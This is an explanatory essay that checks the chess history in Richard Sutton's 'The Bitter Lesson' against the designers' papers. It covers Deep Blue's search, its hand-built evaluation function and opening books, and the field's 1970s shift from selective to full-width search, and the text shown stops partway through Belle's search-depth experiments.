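# How accurate are the historical examples in "The Bitter Lesson"?

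## What the essay says about its four cases

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that Richard Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. It argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". General methods, such as search and learning, work across many tasks and improve with more computation. The rival approach is to build into a program what people already know about the task, such as how masters play chess or how the throat forms a vowel. Sutton holds that researchers have repeatedly favoured the rival approach and that it has lost each time in the long run. He supports this with four histories: chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

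Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act better from a numerical signal of success, called reward. The computing society ACM gave him and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor, the 2024 Turing Award (ACM, 2025). When he wrote the essay he worked at DeepMind, the company that had built the Go program AlphaGo, so he was close to the work on Go and learning. He has since moved away from the mainstream of the field. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he had left the start-up Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning as it runs, on about 20 watts.

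Some researchers now treat the essay's histories as settled. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), a paper on getting computers to reason with sentences, states "We agree with Sutton's historical analysis" and builds on that analysis without checking it further. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that "The Bitter Lesson" was perhaps the most influential essay in the history of AI. Yet Sutton gives no references in the essay and names no AI researcher or program, so anyone who wants to check the histories has to go to the papers of the people who built the systems.

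### Search, evaluation and learning

A chess program can choose a move by search, which means trying out many continuations first. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows why a program cannot search to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

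The program must therefore stop somewhere and judge the position it has reached. The part that does this, without looking any further ahead, is the evaluation function. Shannon offered a simple one. If each letter stands for White's count minus Black's, it comes to this:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

The letters k, q, r, b, n and p stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns), and m for a side's legal moves. Shannon noted that a serious version would need many more terms. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, but also two more isolated pawns and five fewer legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, a slight edge for White. Each property the formula measures is a feature, and the number in front of it is its weight. The piece values came from chess players' experience. Shannon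 admitted that the 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough estimates.

Search then uses the evaluation formula to choose a move. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions to score. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. A deeper search repeats the same alternation over more moves. A faster computer can look further ahead with the same formula and will usually play better, which makes search a general method. But the formula is built from chess knowledge, so Shannon's design still depends on that knowledge and uses search to apply a little of it to a great many positions.

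Learning means that a program sets some of its own numbers from data. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the late 1950s is an early example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how it adjusted the weights on more than thirty measures, chosen by Samuel, of how good a position was. It did so partly through self-play, which means learning from games against itself.

When Sutton writes about Go, he uses the reinforcement learning term "value function", which means an estimate of how things will turn out from a given state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Shannon's evaluation function as the same kind of object. Sutton gave Patel a chess example of how a learner uses a value function. When a player captures a piece, the predicted chance of winning goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture, so the learner doesn't have to wait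 for the end of the game.

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, each of which weights its inputs, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training changes the weights, often millions of them, in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Unlike Samuel's program, whose features he had to supply, such a network can form its own features from raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph.

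Comparing game programs also requires a measure of strength, usually Elo, a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. That is about 76% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead. Researchers can use Elo to measure how much a faster computer or a piece of chess knowledge adds to a program's strength.

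### The argument and its premises

Sutton rests the lesson on four "historical observations":

1. Researchers have repeatedly tried to put what they know into their programs.
2. Doing so "always helps in the short term", and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. Over the long run this approach "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".
4. The breakthrough "eventually arrives by an opposing approach", which scales up computation through search and learning.

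Hardly anyone would dispute that researchers have often built knowledge into their systems. Sutton's claim that this always helps in the short term is stronger, since a single counterexample would refute it, and none of his four histories includes an example of built-in knowledge making a system better. His claim about the long run has two parts. The first is that progress plateaus, which means only that adding more knowledge stops helping. The second is that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, which requires that the knowledge, or the time people spend on it, keep them from a better method. Sutton also claims that breakthroughs come from an *opposing* approach, which requires two camps that a historian could tell apart.

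Sutton attributes the pattern to the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this fall as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Within a single research project, the available computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems almost the only way to improve a method. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is lost to the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

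From this history, Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover structure for themselves, and should leave out human ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. This recommendation goes well beyond the history he cites. A reader could accept that search and learning won in all four cases and still doubt that a system should contain nothing else. A reader could also object that "ultimately" sets no date by which the thesis could be shown to be false.

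Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading of the essay, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that "scale is all you need". Sutton's later remarks fit the soft reading. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview given after Oak Lab was founded, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. To Patel he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next 70 years. If so, the case for the lesson depends mostly on whether its history is accurate.

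### The statements that can be checked

The chess passage concerns the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton writes that the winning methods "were based on massive, deep search" and that this "simpler" approach, with "special hardware and software", proved "vastly more effective". The papers by the machine's designers can largely settle these claims. Sutton also writes that the majority of computer-chess researchers had pursued methods that used human understanding of the game, and that they looked on the result with "dismay" and "were not good losers". By his account, they said that "brute force" search, which examines continuations in bulk instead of a few plausible ones, was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Checking these claims requires knowing what those researchers worked on before 1997 and what they wrote afterwards, and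 the claim about a majority requires something like a count.

Sutton says Go followed the same pattern, "only delayed by a further 20 years". He writes that "enormous initial efforts" went into avoiding search by using human knowledge or the special features of the game, and that all of those efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse", once researchers applied search effectively at scale. This is the most sweeping claim in the four histories, and it is false as written if even one important idea from the older Go programs survived in the later ones. Sutton adds that learning a value function by self-play was "also important", so in Go, unlike in chess, he divides the credit between search and learning.

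For speech recognition, Sutton cites "an early competition, sponsored by DARPA, in the 1970s" (DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense). He contrasts "special methods" that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and the human vocal tract with newer statistical methods based on hidden Markov models (HMMs), which treat the signal as the product of a sequence of unseen states, such as speech sounds. "Again, the statistical methods won out", he writes. This could mean that they won the contest or that they prevailed in the field over the following years, but most readers will take it to mean the contest, because the sentence comes directly after the description of the entrants. He then says that statistics came to dominate language processing "gradually over decades", and that deep learning later relied "even less on human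 knowledge" and used still more computation, together with "huge training sets". He calls the attempts to build in how researchers thought their own minds worked "a colossal waste of researcher's time".

Sutton gives computer vision only four sentences. He writes that early methods looked for edges (abrupt changes in brightness), generalized cylinders (solids formed by sweeping a cross-section along an axis) or SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing small patches of an image so that a program can match them at different sizes and angles. "But today all this is discarded," he writes, and modern networks get far better results with "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small learned filters across the whole image. An invariance means that a certain change to the image, such as a shift to the left, should not change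 the answer. "All" and "only" are again the words to test. The passage is also in some tension with the essay's closing recommendation, because an invariance is a kind of symmetry, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in.

Sutton also notes that learning "did not play a big role in the 1997 program", a concession that is lost when *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* sums up his four cases as ones in which search *and learning* at scale overtook hand-engineering every time. He doesn't name the program, but his reference to Kasparov makes clear that it was IBM's Deep Blue. He calls its approach "simpler" but never says that it lacked chess knowledge. Finding chess knowledge in Deep Blue, however much, would therefore not by itself contradict any sentence of the essay, though it could weaken the contrast the passage is meant to draw.

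The essay doesn't name AlphaGo either, and it is less clear which program it means. It places success in Go 20 years after the 1997 chess result, which would be 2017. ACM dates AlphaGo's victories over the best human players to 2016 and 2017, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also appeared in 2017. Sutton's remarks about self-play and human knowledge may fit one of these programs better than the other.

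### Three forms of human knowledge

The argument depends on the term "human knowledge", which Sutton never defines. Brooks criticised it on this point within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that people design convolution into a network so that it can recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and that people who label millions of training images are putting knowledge into the system "just as much" as if they had programmed it directly. He called the claim that AI succeeds without human input "sleight of hand".

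Brooks is right that the human contribution can move from one place to another. But if every contribution counts equally, then every AI system rests on human knowledge, and the history of the field is no evidence for or against the essay's argument. It is more useful to distinguish three forms. Hand-written knowledge is the facts, rules, weights or features that people put directly into a system, such as the value of 9 for a queen in Shannon's formula. Human examples are records of human behaviour that a system learns from, such as strong players' games or images that people have labelled. Design assumptions are assumptions about the task that are built into a system's structure, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

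An invented case shows how the lesson drawn from a result depends on what counts as human knowledge. Two teams build programs to pick out poisonous mushrooms in photographs. One team interviews experienced pickers and writes 200 rules about caps, gills and stems. The other has an expert label 100,000 photographs and trains a convolutional network on them, using a thousand times as much computation. The network makes far fewer mistakes. If only hand-written knowledge counts, the program without any has won, just as Sutton would predict. If human examples count, the network learned from 100,000 expert judgements that the other program didn't have, and one could equally say that more human knowledge won. If design assumptions count, the network has built-in knowledge too, because its designers assumed that gills look the same anywhere in the picture. The network's advantages in accuracy and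 computation are the same under all three definitions.

Sutton has not been consistent about whether training data produced by people counts as computation or as human knowledge. The 2019 essay puts the "huge training sets" of speech recognition on the side of computation, although much of that material consisted of recordings that people had transcribed. In 2025 he told Patel that large language models, which learn mostly from text that people have written, are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. By that later standard, human examples belong with the human knowledge that the essay says loses to computation. Rogers makes a related point that a program can generate as much play as it needs to learn a game, while in language human knowledge is a large part of what the system is supposed to model.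 Speech recognition is closer to language than to Go in this respect, since only people can establish which words a recording contains.

### Four tests for each case

How strongly a history supports the lesson doesn't depend only on whether every detail is correct. We can use four questions to assess accuracy and support separately.

1. Is the statement literally true? This concerns the words on the page: whether most chess researchers were dismayed, whether an HMM system won the contest, whether vision researchers discarded edges and SIFT.
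2. Was the contrast between the camps real? Sutton needs one side that relied on human knowledge and an opposing side that relied on computation. If the winners also used a great deal of hand-written knowledge, or the losers also searched heavily, the result tells us less about which approach is better.
3. Did computation cause the win? Winners often have more computation and also better engineering, more data or a new idea. The best evidence is a comparison in which only one thing changes, such as the same program on a faster machine, or the same machine with some of the knowledge taken out.
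4. Did the knowledge later disappear? Sutton's claim is about the long run, so the year of the famous victory is too early to stop looking. Hand-written knowledge may vanish soon afterwards, survive for decades inside winning systems, or give way to human examples and design assumptions.

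## What Deep Blue contained and why it beat Kasparov

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Sutton credits the win to a "simpler" approach based on massive search. Deep Blue did examine more than a hundred million positions a second, but it scored them with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features, most of which its designers had written and tuned by hand. In *Deep Blue* (2001), the fullest account of the machine, its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the win to both the search and the evaluation function.

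### How the search worked

Chess programmers measure search depth in ply. One ply is a move by one side, so 12 ply means six moves by each player. Deep Blue's search followed the same principle as Shannon's illustration.

A method called alpha-beta lets the program reach the same answer with far less work. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains it in terms of refutations. If a move leaves the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, that one reply is enough to reject the move. In Shannon's example, White's three moves were worth +1, −7 and −6, and Black had three replies to each. A program that starts with the +1 move has to score all three replies to it. If the first reply it tries against each of the other two moves leaves White with less than +1, it can reject those moves without scoring the remaining replies. It then scores five positions instead of nine.

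At best, alpha-beta reduces the number of positions a program must search to about the square root of what it would otherwise be, as *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) points out, so the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. At worst, when the program always tries the weakest moves first, alpha-beta doesn't reduce the number at all. Deep Blue's chips therefore tried captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. Alpha-beta itself contains no chess knowledge and works for other two-player games, so it is a good example of a general method.

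Deep Blue divided the search among three layers of processors. It ran on 30 linked IBM computers, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. In a 12-ply search, one computer acted as master and searched the first four ply, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 computers then searched four ply further, reaching about a million. The chips searched the last four ply and scored the results. According to Hsu, the software on the general-purpose computers handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth. The team could therefore write elaborate rules about where to search without slowing the machine down.

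Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 chips could in theory search about a billion. Keeping so many processors busy was difficult, and the team estimated that the full machine ran at only about 8% to 12% efficiency. In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second. At that rate, it could search about 23 billion positions in three minutes, the normal allowance for a move. A three-minute search reached an average "full-width" depth of 12.2 ply, meaning that the program considered every continuation to that depth except those it could safely rule out.

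A search that stops at a fixed depth can badly misjudge a position. If the last move it examines is a queen taking a pawn, the program will count the pawn as won even if the opponent can then take the queen. Deep Blue therefore kept searching captures and some checks past the depth limit until the position was calm, a procedure called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four ply deeper without it.

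Campbell and colleagues also wanted the search to follow some lines much further than others, an idea they took from human play. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to the chess master Mike Valvo, and it was clear to them that Valvo had looked significantly deeper than the machine. Strong players can do this because they concentrate on forcing lines, in which one side has few reasonable replies.

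Deep Blue imitated this with a system of credits. When a move was much better than every alternative, the program treated it as forced and gave credit to the side that had to play it. Once a side's credit passed 2, the program converted the excess into extra depth. For example, a credit of 2.5 added one ply, and 3.25 added two. The other side had to give up the same amount, which helped to keep the search from growing without end. Most of these rules could apply to any game, but a few were specific to chess, such as extra credit after the advance of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). The scheme typically reduced the full-width depth by about two ply, but it let the search reach about 40 ply along forcing lines.

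The most famous move of the match came from a search of this kind. On move 37 of game 2, Deep Blue passed up a queen move that would have won material and instead moved a bishop to the centre. Kasparov thought only the world's top players could find such a move, and he suggested that a person had intervened. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) explains that the move was within reach of the machine's search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it and found that the queen move would give Kasparov strong counterplay, while the bishop move kept the gains without allowing it. Campbell and colleagues later ran a small version of Deep Blue on the same position and estimated that, at a nominal depth of 12 ply, its longest lines ran to between 29 and 39 ply.

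This is good evidence for Sutton's emphasis on search. But the machine also had to score the counterplay above the material, and that score came from its evaluation function.

### The chess knowledge on the chips

Deep Blue's evaluation function, like Shannon's, added up the values of features, but it had about 8,000 of them. The simplest gave a value to a particular piece on a particular square. Some were far more elaborate. For example, before a king had castled (moved into shelter beside a rook), the chip calculated three safety scores, one for castling on each side and one for staying in the centre. It then combined them according to how easy each kind of castling was and how safe the king would be in each place.

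The figure of 8,000 somewhat exaggerates the number of ideas, because the features fall into 38 groups and many are variations on the same idea. For instance, a single table of piece positions accounts for 1,024 entries. Even so, Deep Thought had only four groups, and Hsu thought the new function was probably "more complicated than anything ever described in the computer chess literature".

A large part of the "special hardware" that Sutton mentions existed to apply this knowledge. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that the evaluation function took up two thirds of the first chip's area, and the part that controlled the alpha-beta search only about 5%. The designers put the knowledge into hardware because each new feature in an ordinary chess program takes time to compute, so a better evaluation can make the program play worse by slowing its search. On the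 chip, evaluation took the same amount of time no matter how many of the available features the team used.

The team had already met this problem with Deep Thought 2, the machine between Deep Thought and Deep Blue. Its hardware could not recognise an ending in which each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on squares of different colours. Such endings are often drawn. The team added a software patch for this and similar gaps, which slowed the whole system and caused many errors where hardware and software met. They kept the patch because they thought the missing knowledge was worth more than the lost speed. The episode supports Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge complicates a system, but it also shows the designers choosing to give up computation for knowledge.

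People created and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. Campbell and colleagues describe only two cases in which automated analysis helped. In the first, a program varied the weights of selected features in the 1996 machine to see whether they settled on stable values. When they didn't, a person re-examined the feature, and the team substantially revised several as a result, including those for king safety and rooks. In the second, the team used comparison training, which adjusts weights so that an expert's choice of move ranks above the alternatives. They applied it to the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, found that their hand-set values were consistently too low, and raised them before the 1997 match. There is some evidence that this improved the machine's play. Sutton's remark that learning "did not play a big role" in Deep Blue is therefore accurate,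 and the little learning there was drew partly on human examples.

### One table in detail: rooks on files

Campbell and colleagues describe one part of the evaluation function in full. A file is one of the eight columns of the board, which players label a to h. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is usually stronger on a file that pawns don't block. For each file, and for each side in turn, the chip checked five properties:

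- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file;
- how well the enemy obstructed the file or protected that pawn (four cases);
- whether the side had a pawn of its own on the file;
- how many of the side's rooks stood there without being stuck behind its own pawns (none, one or two);
- how close the file was to the centre (four grades).

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations for each colour, and each had its own entry in a table. Each entry contained a base value for the rooks and two multipliers that linked the rooks to the safety of the enemy king. The chip used one multiplier when both players had castled on the same side of the board and the other when they had castled on opposite sides.

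Here is an example of how the table worked, using invented numbers. Suppose White has one rook on the f-file, with no pawns in the way and safe access to the far end of the board, and Black's king has castled on the next file. Suppose also that the base value is 20, where a pawn is worth 100, and the multiplier is 1.5. The chip adds 20 points to White's score. It also passes 20 × 1.5 = 30 points to the king-safety calculation, which scales them by how many pieces remain. The 30 points have almost their full effect while most of the pieces are on the board, but count for almost nothing in an endgame, when an attack on the king is unlikely.

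Another rule covered a rook behind one of its own pawns. The chip normally treated such a rook as blocked. But if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook received about half the value of an open file (10 points instead of 20 in this example). Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was "of critical importance in Game 2".

The moves of game 2 show why the rule could matter. By move 25 Deep Blue had placed both rooks behind its a-pawn, which could open the file by capturing a Black pawn. It did not capture until move 36, about 22 ply after the second rook arrived and well beyond its average full-width search depth of 12.2 ply. Deep Blue was therefore unlikely to find the reason for placing the rooks there through search alone, but the rule favored placing them there in advance. This is the clearest example of a hand-written rule that helped Deep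 Blue win, and it comes from the same game as the best-known product of its search.

### Opening books and endgame databases

Chess programs usually choose their first moves from an opening book, a store of positions with recommended moves. Deep Blue's book held about 4,000 positions. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin did most of the work on it, with help from three other grandmasters, and the team checked every position by running Deep Blue on it overnight. They favoured openings that led to positions the machine played well.

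When its opening book had no move for a position, Deep Blue used an "extended book", a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. The extended book gave a move a bonus or a penalty based on how often strong players had chosen it, how good those players were, how recently they had played it, how well it had turned out, and what chess commentators had written about it. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn.

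Suppose that in the starting position the search scores advancing the queen's pawn at 25 and advancing the king's pawn at 32. Deep Blue would advance the king's pawn based on the search alone, but a 10-point bonus from the extended book raises the queen's pawn move to 35, so it plays that instead. If the search had scored the king's pawn move at 40, Deep Blue would have played it despite the bonus. The extended book influenced the search without replacing it, except when one move had a far larger bonus than the rest. Deep Blue could then play that move without searching.

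In game 2, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight directly from the extended book, so it chose the first 17 of its 45 moves without searching during the game. Deep Blue therefore contained both hand-written knowledge, in the opening book, and human examples, in the extended book.

Deep Blue also had endgame databases that recorded whether a side was lost in any position with five or fewer pieces, and in some with six. These were computed exhaustively, so they don't count as human knowledge. According to Campbell and colleagues, they "did not play a critical role" against Kasparov. Only game 4 of the 1997 match came close to needing them, and there the chips already held enough endgame patterns to recognise the draws that could have arisen. The team's most thorough opening preparation mattered even less, because it was for openings they expected from Kasparov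 and none of it came up in the match.

### What changed between 1996 and 1997

Kasparov had played an earlier version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but he won the last two and took the match 4–2. Hsu thought Kasparov had found the machine's weak points, and he concluded that speed alone had not been enough. Campbell and colleagues give the following figures for the two versions.

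| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second, each chip | 1.6–2 million | 2–2.5 million |
| Positions per second, whole machine | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Groups of features | 32 | 38 |
| Result against Kasparov | lost 4–2 | won 3.5–2.5 |

After the 1996 match, the team judged the machine's searching ability acceptable and spent "the vast majority" of their time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. Many of the new features addressed specific problems seen in the games against Kasparov or in practice games against Benjamin. Hsu writes that the team wanted the new chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible, with speed second. He says more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess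 knowledge instead. They also changed the weights of some features between games of the rematch.

As a graduate student, Hsu had set out to test whether simply speeding up existing chess machines would be enough to beat the champion, but he later came to think that it might not be, according to *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002). The article is a review of Hsu's memoir by a psychologist who was in the Deep Blue control room throughout the 1997 match.

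Sutton argues that time spent on knowledge is time not spent on computation. This was true of the designers' working hours, which they chose to spend on knowledge. But the machine also became about twice as fast between the two matches, because it had more than twice as many chips and each chip was faster. Since knowledge and speed improved together, comparing the matches can't show how much each contributed.

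### How much speed can explain

The best argument that speed explains Deep Blue's win comes from a forecast its designers made before either match. Hsu and colleagues drew on experiments in which Belle, a chess machine from around 1980, played against itself at different search depths. At the shallower depths, each extra ply added about 200 rating points and required about six times the speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second in 1989. The team rated Deep Thought 350 points behind Kasparov and allowed him up to 200 more because he had studied all its games. Closing a gap of 550 points would take about three more ply, which would require 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed, or about 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in 1997, when it beat Kasparov.

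The forecast was impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed as well as it seems to. Only search depth changed in the Belle experiments, and the gains began to shrink beyond eight ply. Later, faster machines did better than Belle's curve predicted. Hsu and colleagues were unsure why, but they suggested that the newer machines searched more selectively and that deep searches might need different kinds of chess knowledge. In the same paper, they write that one lesson from Deep Thought 2 was that designers have to fill gaps in long-range chess knowledge explicitly.

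The match scores give a rough check on the forecast. On the Elo scale, scoring 2 points out of 6 corresponds to playing about 120 points below the opponent, and 3.5 out of 6 to playing about 60 points above, so Deep Blue improved by about 180 points between the matches. Hsu and colleagues estimated that doubling the speed was worth close to 100 points, which would leave about 80 for everything else. But with only six games in each match, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the improvement. For example, Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn, the match would have ended 3–3, the improvement would have been about 120 points, and the doubling of speed could have explained nearly all of it.

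Kasparov's mistakes make the result even harder to interpret. In game 6, he made a mistake on his seventh move, in an opening he rarely played, and lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess overall but failed to take his chances. They also blamed his poor preparation and his choice of unfamiliar openings. They credited Deep Blue's increased speed and the extensive tuning by Benjamin and others, and thought its biggest advances were in the evaluation function.

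One set of test games comes closer to a controlled comparison. In early 1997, a hardware bug slowed one of the new chips to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so it searched about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. It won all ten games the team played against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs. Since the speeds were similar, something other than speed must explain the difference in strength.

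The evaluation function is the natural explanation for the chips' success against commercial programs. Hsu noted that those programs had serious positional weaknesses, which his chips exploited repeatedly. But the chips and the programs may also have searched differently, so the evaluation function may not fully explain the results. Hsu also warned that results against these programs were no guide to the chip's real playing strength.

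The decisive test of whether computation caused the win would have been to run all 480 chips with a much simpler evaluation function, but no such games took place. The 1997 version of Deep Blue played only six games, all against Kasparov. On the available evidence, a much slower machine would probably have lost, and a machine with much less chess knowledge might well have lost too. Campbell and colleagues similarly write that the victory was "not the result of any one factor" and that the large search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation function "were all critical".

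### Deep Blue as a hybrid

In notes replying to Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen agreed that Deep Blue was a triumph of massive search, but he called it a triumph of expert chess knowledge too, and therefore a hybrid. His main example was the rule about rooks behind pawns. He also guessed, while admitting he had no evidence, that a system like AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess entirely by self-play, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. The guess is plausible because learning by self-play requires a great deal of computation, and it would fit Sutton's own view that human knowledge helps in the short term. Sutton's essay presents Deep Blue as a victory over human knowledge, but the machine is at least as good an example of human knowledge helping a search program to win.

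A defender of Sutton can reply that he was comparing Deep Blue with early chess programs, which examined only a few plausible moves in each position, as a person does. Marsland and Björnsson, writing just before the 1997 match, explain that these programs often overlooked good moves and played poorly, and that programs which searched every move replaced them as computers became faster. Deep Blue also searched every move, so its approach was simpler in the sense that it needed no theory of how a master chooses which moves to think about.

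Marsland and Björnsson also call the knowledge in the chess programs of their day "primitive by human standards". The programs accounted for basics such as king safety and pawn structure but lacked long-term plans and knowledge of how pieces work together. Deep search partly made up for these gaps. This supports the defence too, although Deep Blue contained more chess knowledge than a typical program, including tables that adjusted the score for pairs of pieces that work well together, such as a queen and a knight.

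The defence works for the phrase "search-based" and partly for "simpler". It also fits "vastly more effective", which is reasonable as a comparison with programs that considered only a few moves, though it would be an odd description of a one-point win over Kasparov. But it narrows what the chess case can prove, because the method that lost was using human knowledge to decide which moves to examine. Deep Blue also used human knowledge to judge how good a position was, and its designers had worked hard to add more of it. The defence also assumes that programs that considered only a few moves were still the main alternative in 1997, and that most computer-chess researchers had been working on them.

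## Whether chess researchers had opposed brute-force search

By 1997, full-width search had been the norm in competitive chess programs for about 17 years. The human-style approach that Sutton says lost had led the field until the early 1970s, when the developers who had been most successful with it gave it up. Some researchers regretted the turn to search, but mainly because they learned little about thinking from it, and several had said so years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

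### From selective to full-width search

In 1950, Shannon described two strategies for chess programs. Type A is full-width search. Type B, or selective search, examines only a few promising moves in each position. Shannon expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, notes that Shannon much preferred Type B, which was closer to how people play, although he worked out only Type A in detail.

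A selective (Type B) program can look further ahead than a full-width search for roughly the same work, but it risks discarding the best move. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35. With W moves in each position and an even depth of D ply, alpha-beta must score at least 2W^(D/2) − 1 final positions. For a full-width search of four ply, that is 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 positions. A selective program that keeps seven moves in each position needs to score only 97 at the same depth, and could look seven ply ahead for roughly the work of the full-width search. But if it overlooks the best move one time in 20, it will keep the whole of the best line over seven ply only about 70% of the time (0.95^7), and a single omission can lose the game.

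Most of the strong early programs accepted this risk. One was Mac Hack Six, written by Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT, which in 1967 became the first program to beat a person in an official tournament. A research report by the programmer Richard Cichelli, printed with ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), describes the field in August of that year. Greenblatt's program and Northwestern University's Chess 3.6 used chess knowledge to choose which moves to consider, and scored fewer than 20,000 final positions in a search. A brute-force program called TECH scored up to 500,000, based only on which pieces were left, and spent less than 5% of its time on chess knowledge. Versions of the selective Northwestern program had won all three national championships held by then. Sutton's description of the field would have been roughly right at the time.

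The change came from David Slate and Larry Atkin, the main developers of Northwestern's winning program, who had grown deeply dissatisfied with its routine for picking plausible moves. In an account that Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* reproduces, they write that they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Their rewritten program, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 national championship within months. It lost to a selective program, Chaos, at the first world computer championship in 1974, but its successors won four more national titles and the 1977 world title.

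Since the same people wrote both versions, this is a better comparison of the two strategies than anything in the Kasparov match. It is still imperfect, because Slate and Atkin rewrote the whole program, including its evaluation function, and the selective version had been winning too.

Other programmers also switched to brute-force search. At the 1980 world championship, Chaos, which Marsland calls "one of the few remaining selective search programs", tied for first place with Belle, a machine with special chess hardware. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Cray Blitz, the 1983 world champion, had also begun as a selective program. Its programmers switched to brute force when they got a faster computer, because the time they saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. Deep Thought, which won the title in 1989, took Belle's approach further by putting the hardware on a chip.

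Historians and participants give different dates for the shift to full-width search. Ensmenger writes that minimax, the alternating search in Shannon's illustration, had displaced every other approach by the end of the 1960s. But selective programs also used minimax, applying it to fewer moves. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had backed an early chess program at Stanford, put the change at about 1969. Slate and Atkin's own date of 1973 is more credible, since Cichelli's report shows that the leading programs were still selective that summer. Full-width search was therefore a minority method in 1973 and the usual one by 1980, though a selective program from the University of Alberta tied for second place at a 1983 tournament.

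Programmers who made the switch kept chess knowledge in their programs but no longer trusted it to decide which moves to ignore. Cray Blitz kept much of its knowledge, and Chess 4.0 had a separate module for what its programmers called the "chess decisions". By 1997 most programs were skipping some moves again, but by a different method. Marsland and Björnsson describe the most common one, the null move, in which the program tries passing its turn. If a shallower search shows that its position would still be good enough to reject the line, the program doesn't search the line in full. The method relies on the fact that making a move in chess is nearly always better than passing, but it doesn't require a theory of how masters choose moves.

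### What an extra ply was worth

Programmers had a practical reason to prefer search, since they could measure how much it improved play. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, ran the two experiments behind the Deep Blue team's forecast. In the first, Belle played 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper, starting with three ply against four. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. These results put the deeper searcher ahead by about 240 and 170 Elo points. In the second experiment, Thompson played versions searching four to nine ply against one another, with 20 games for each pairing.

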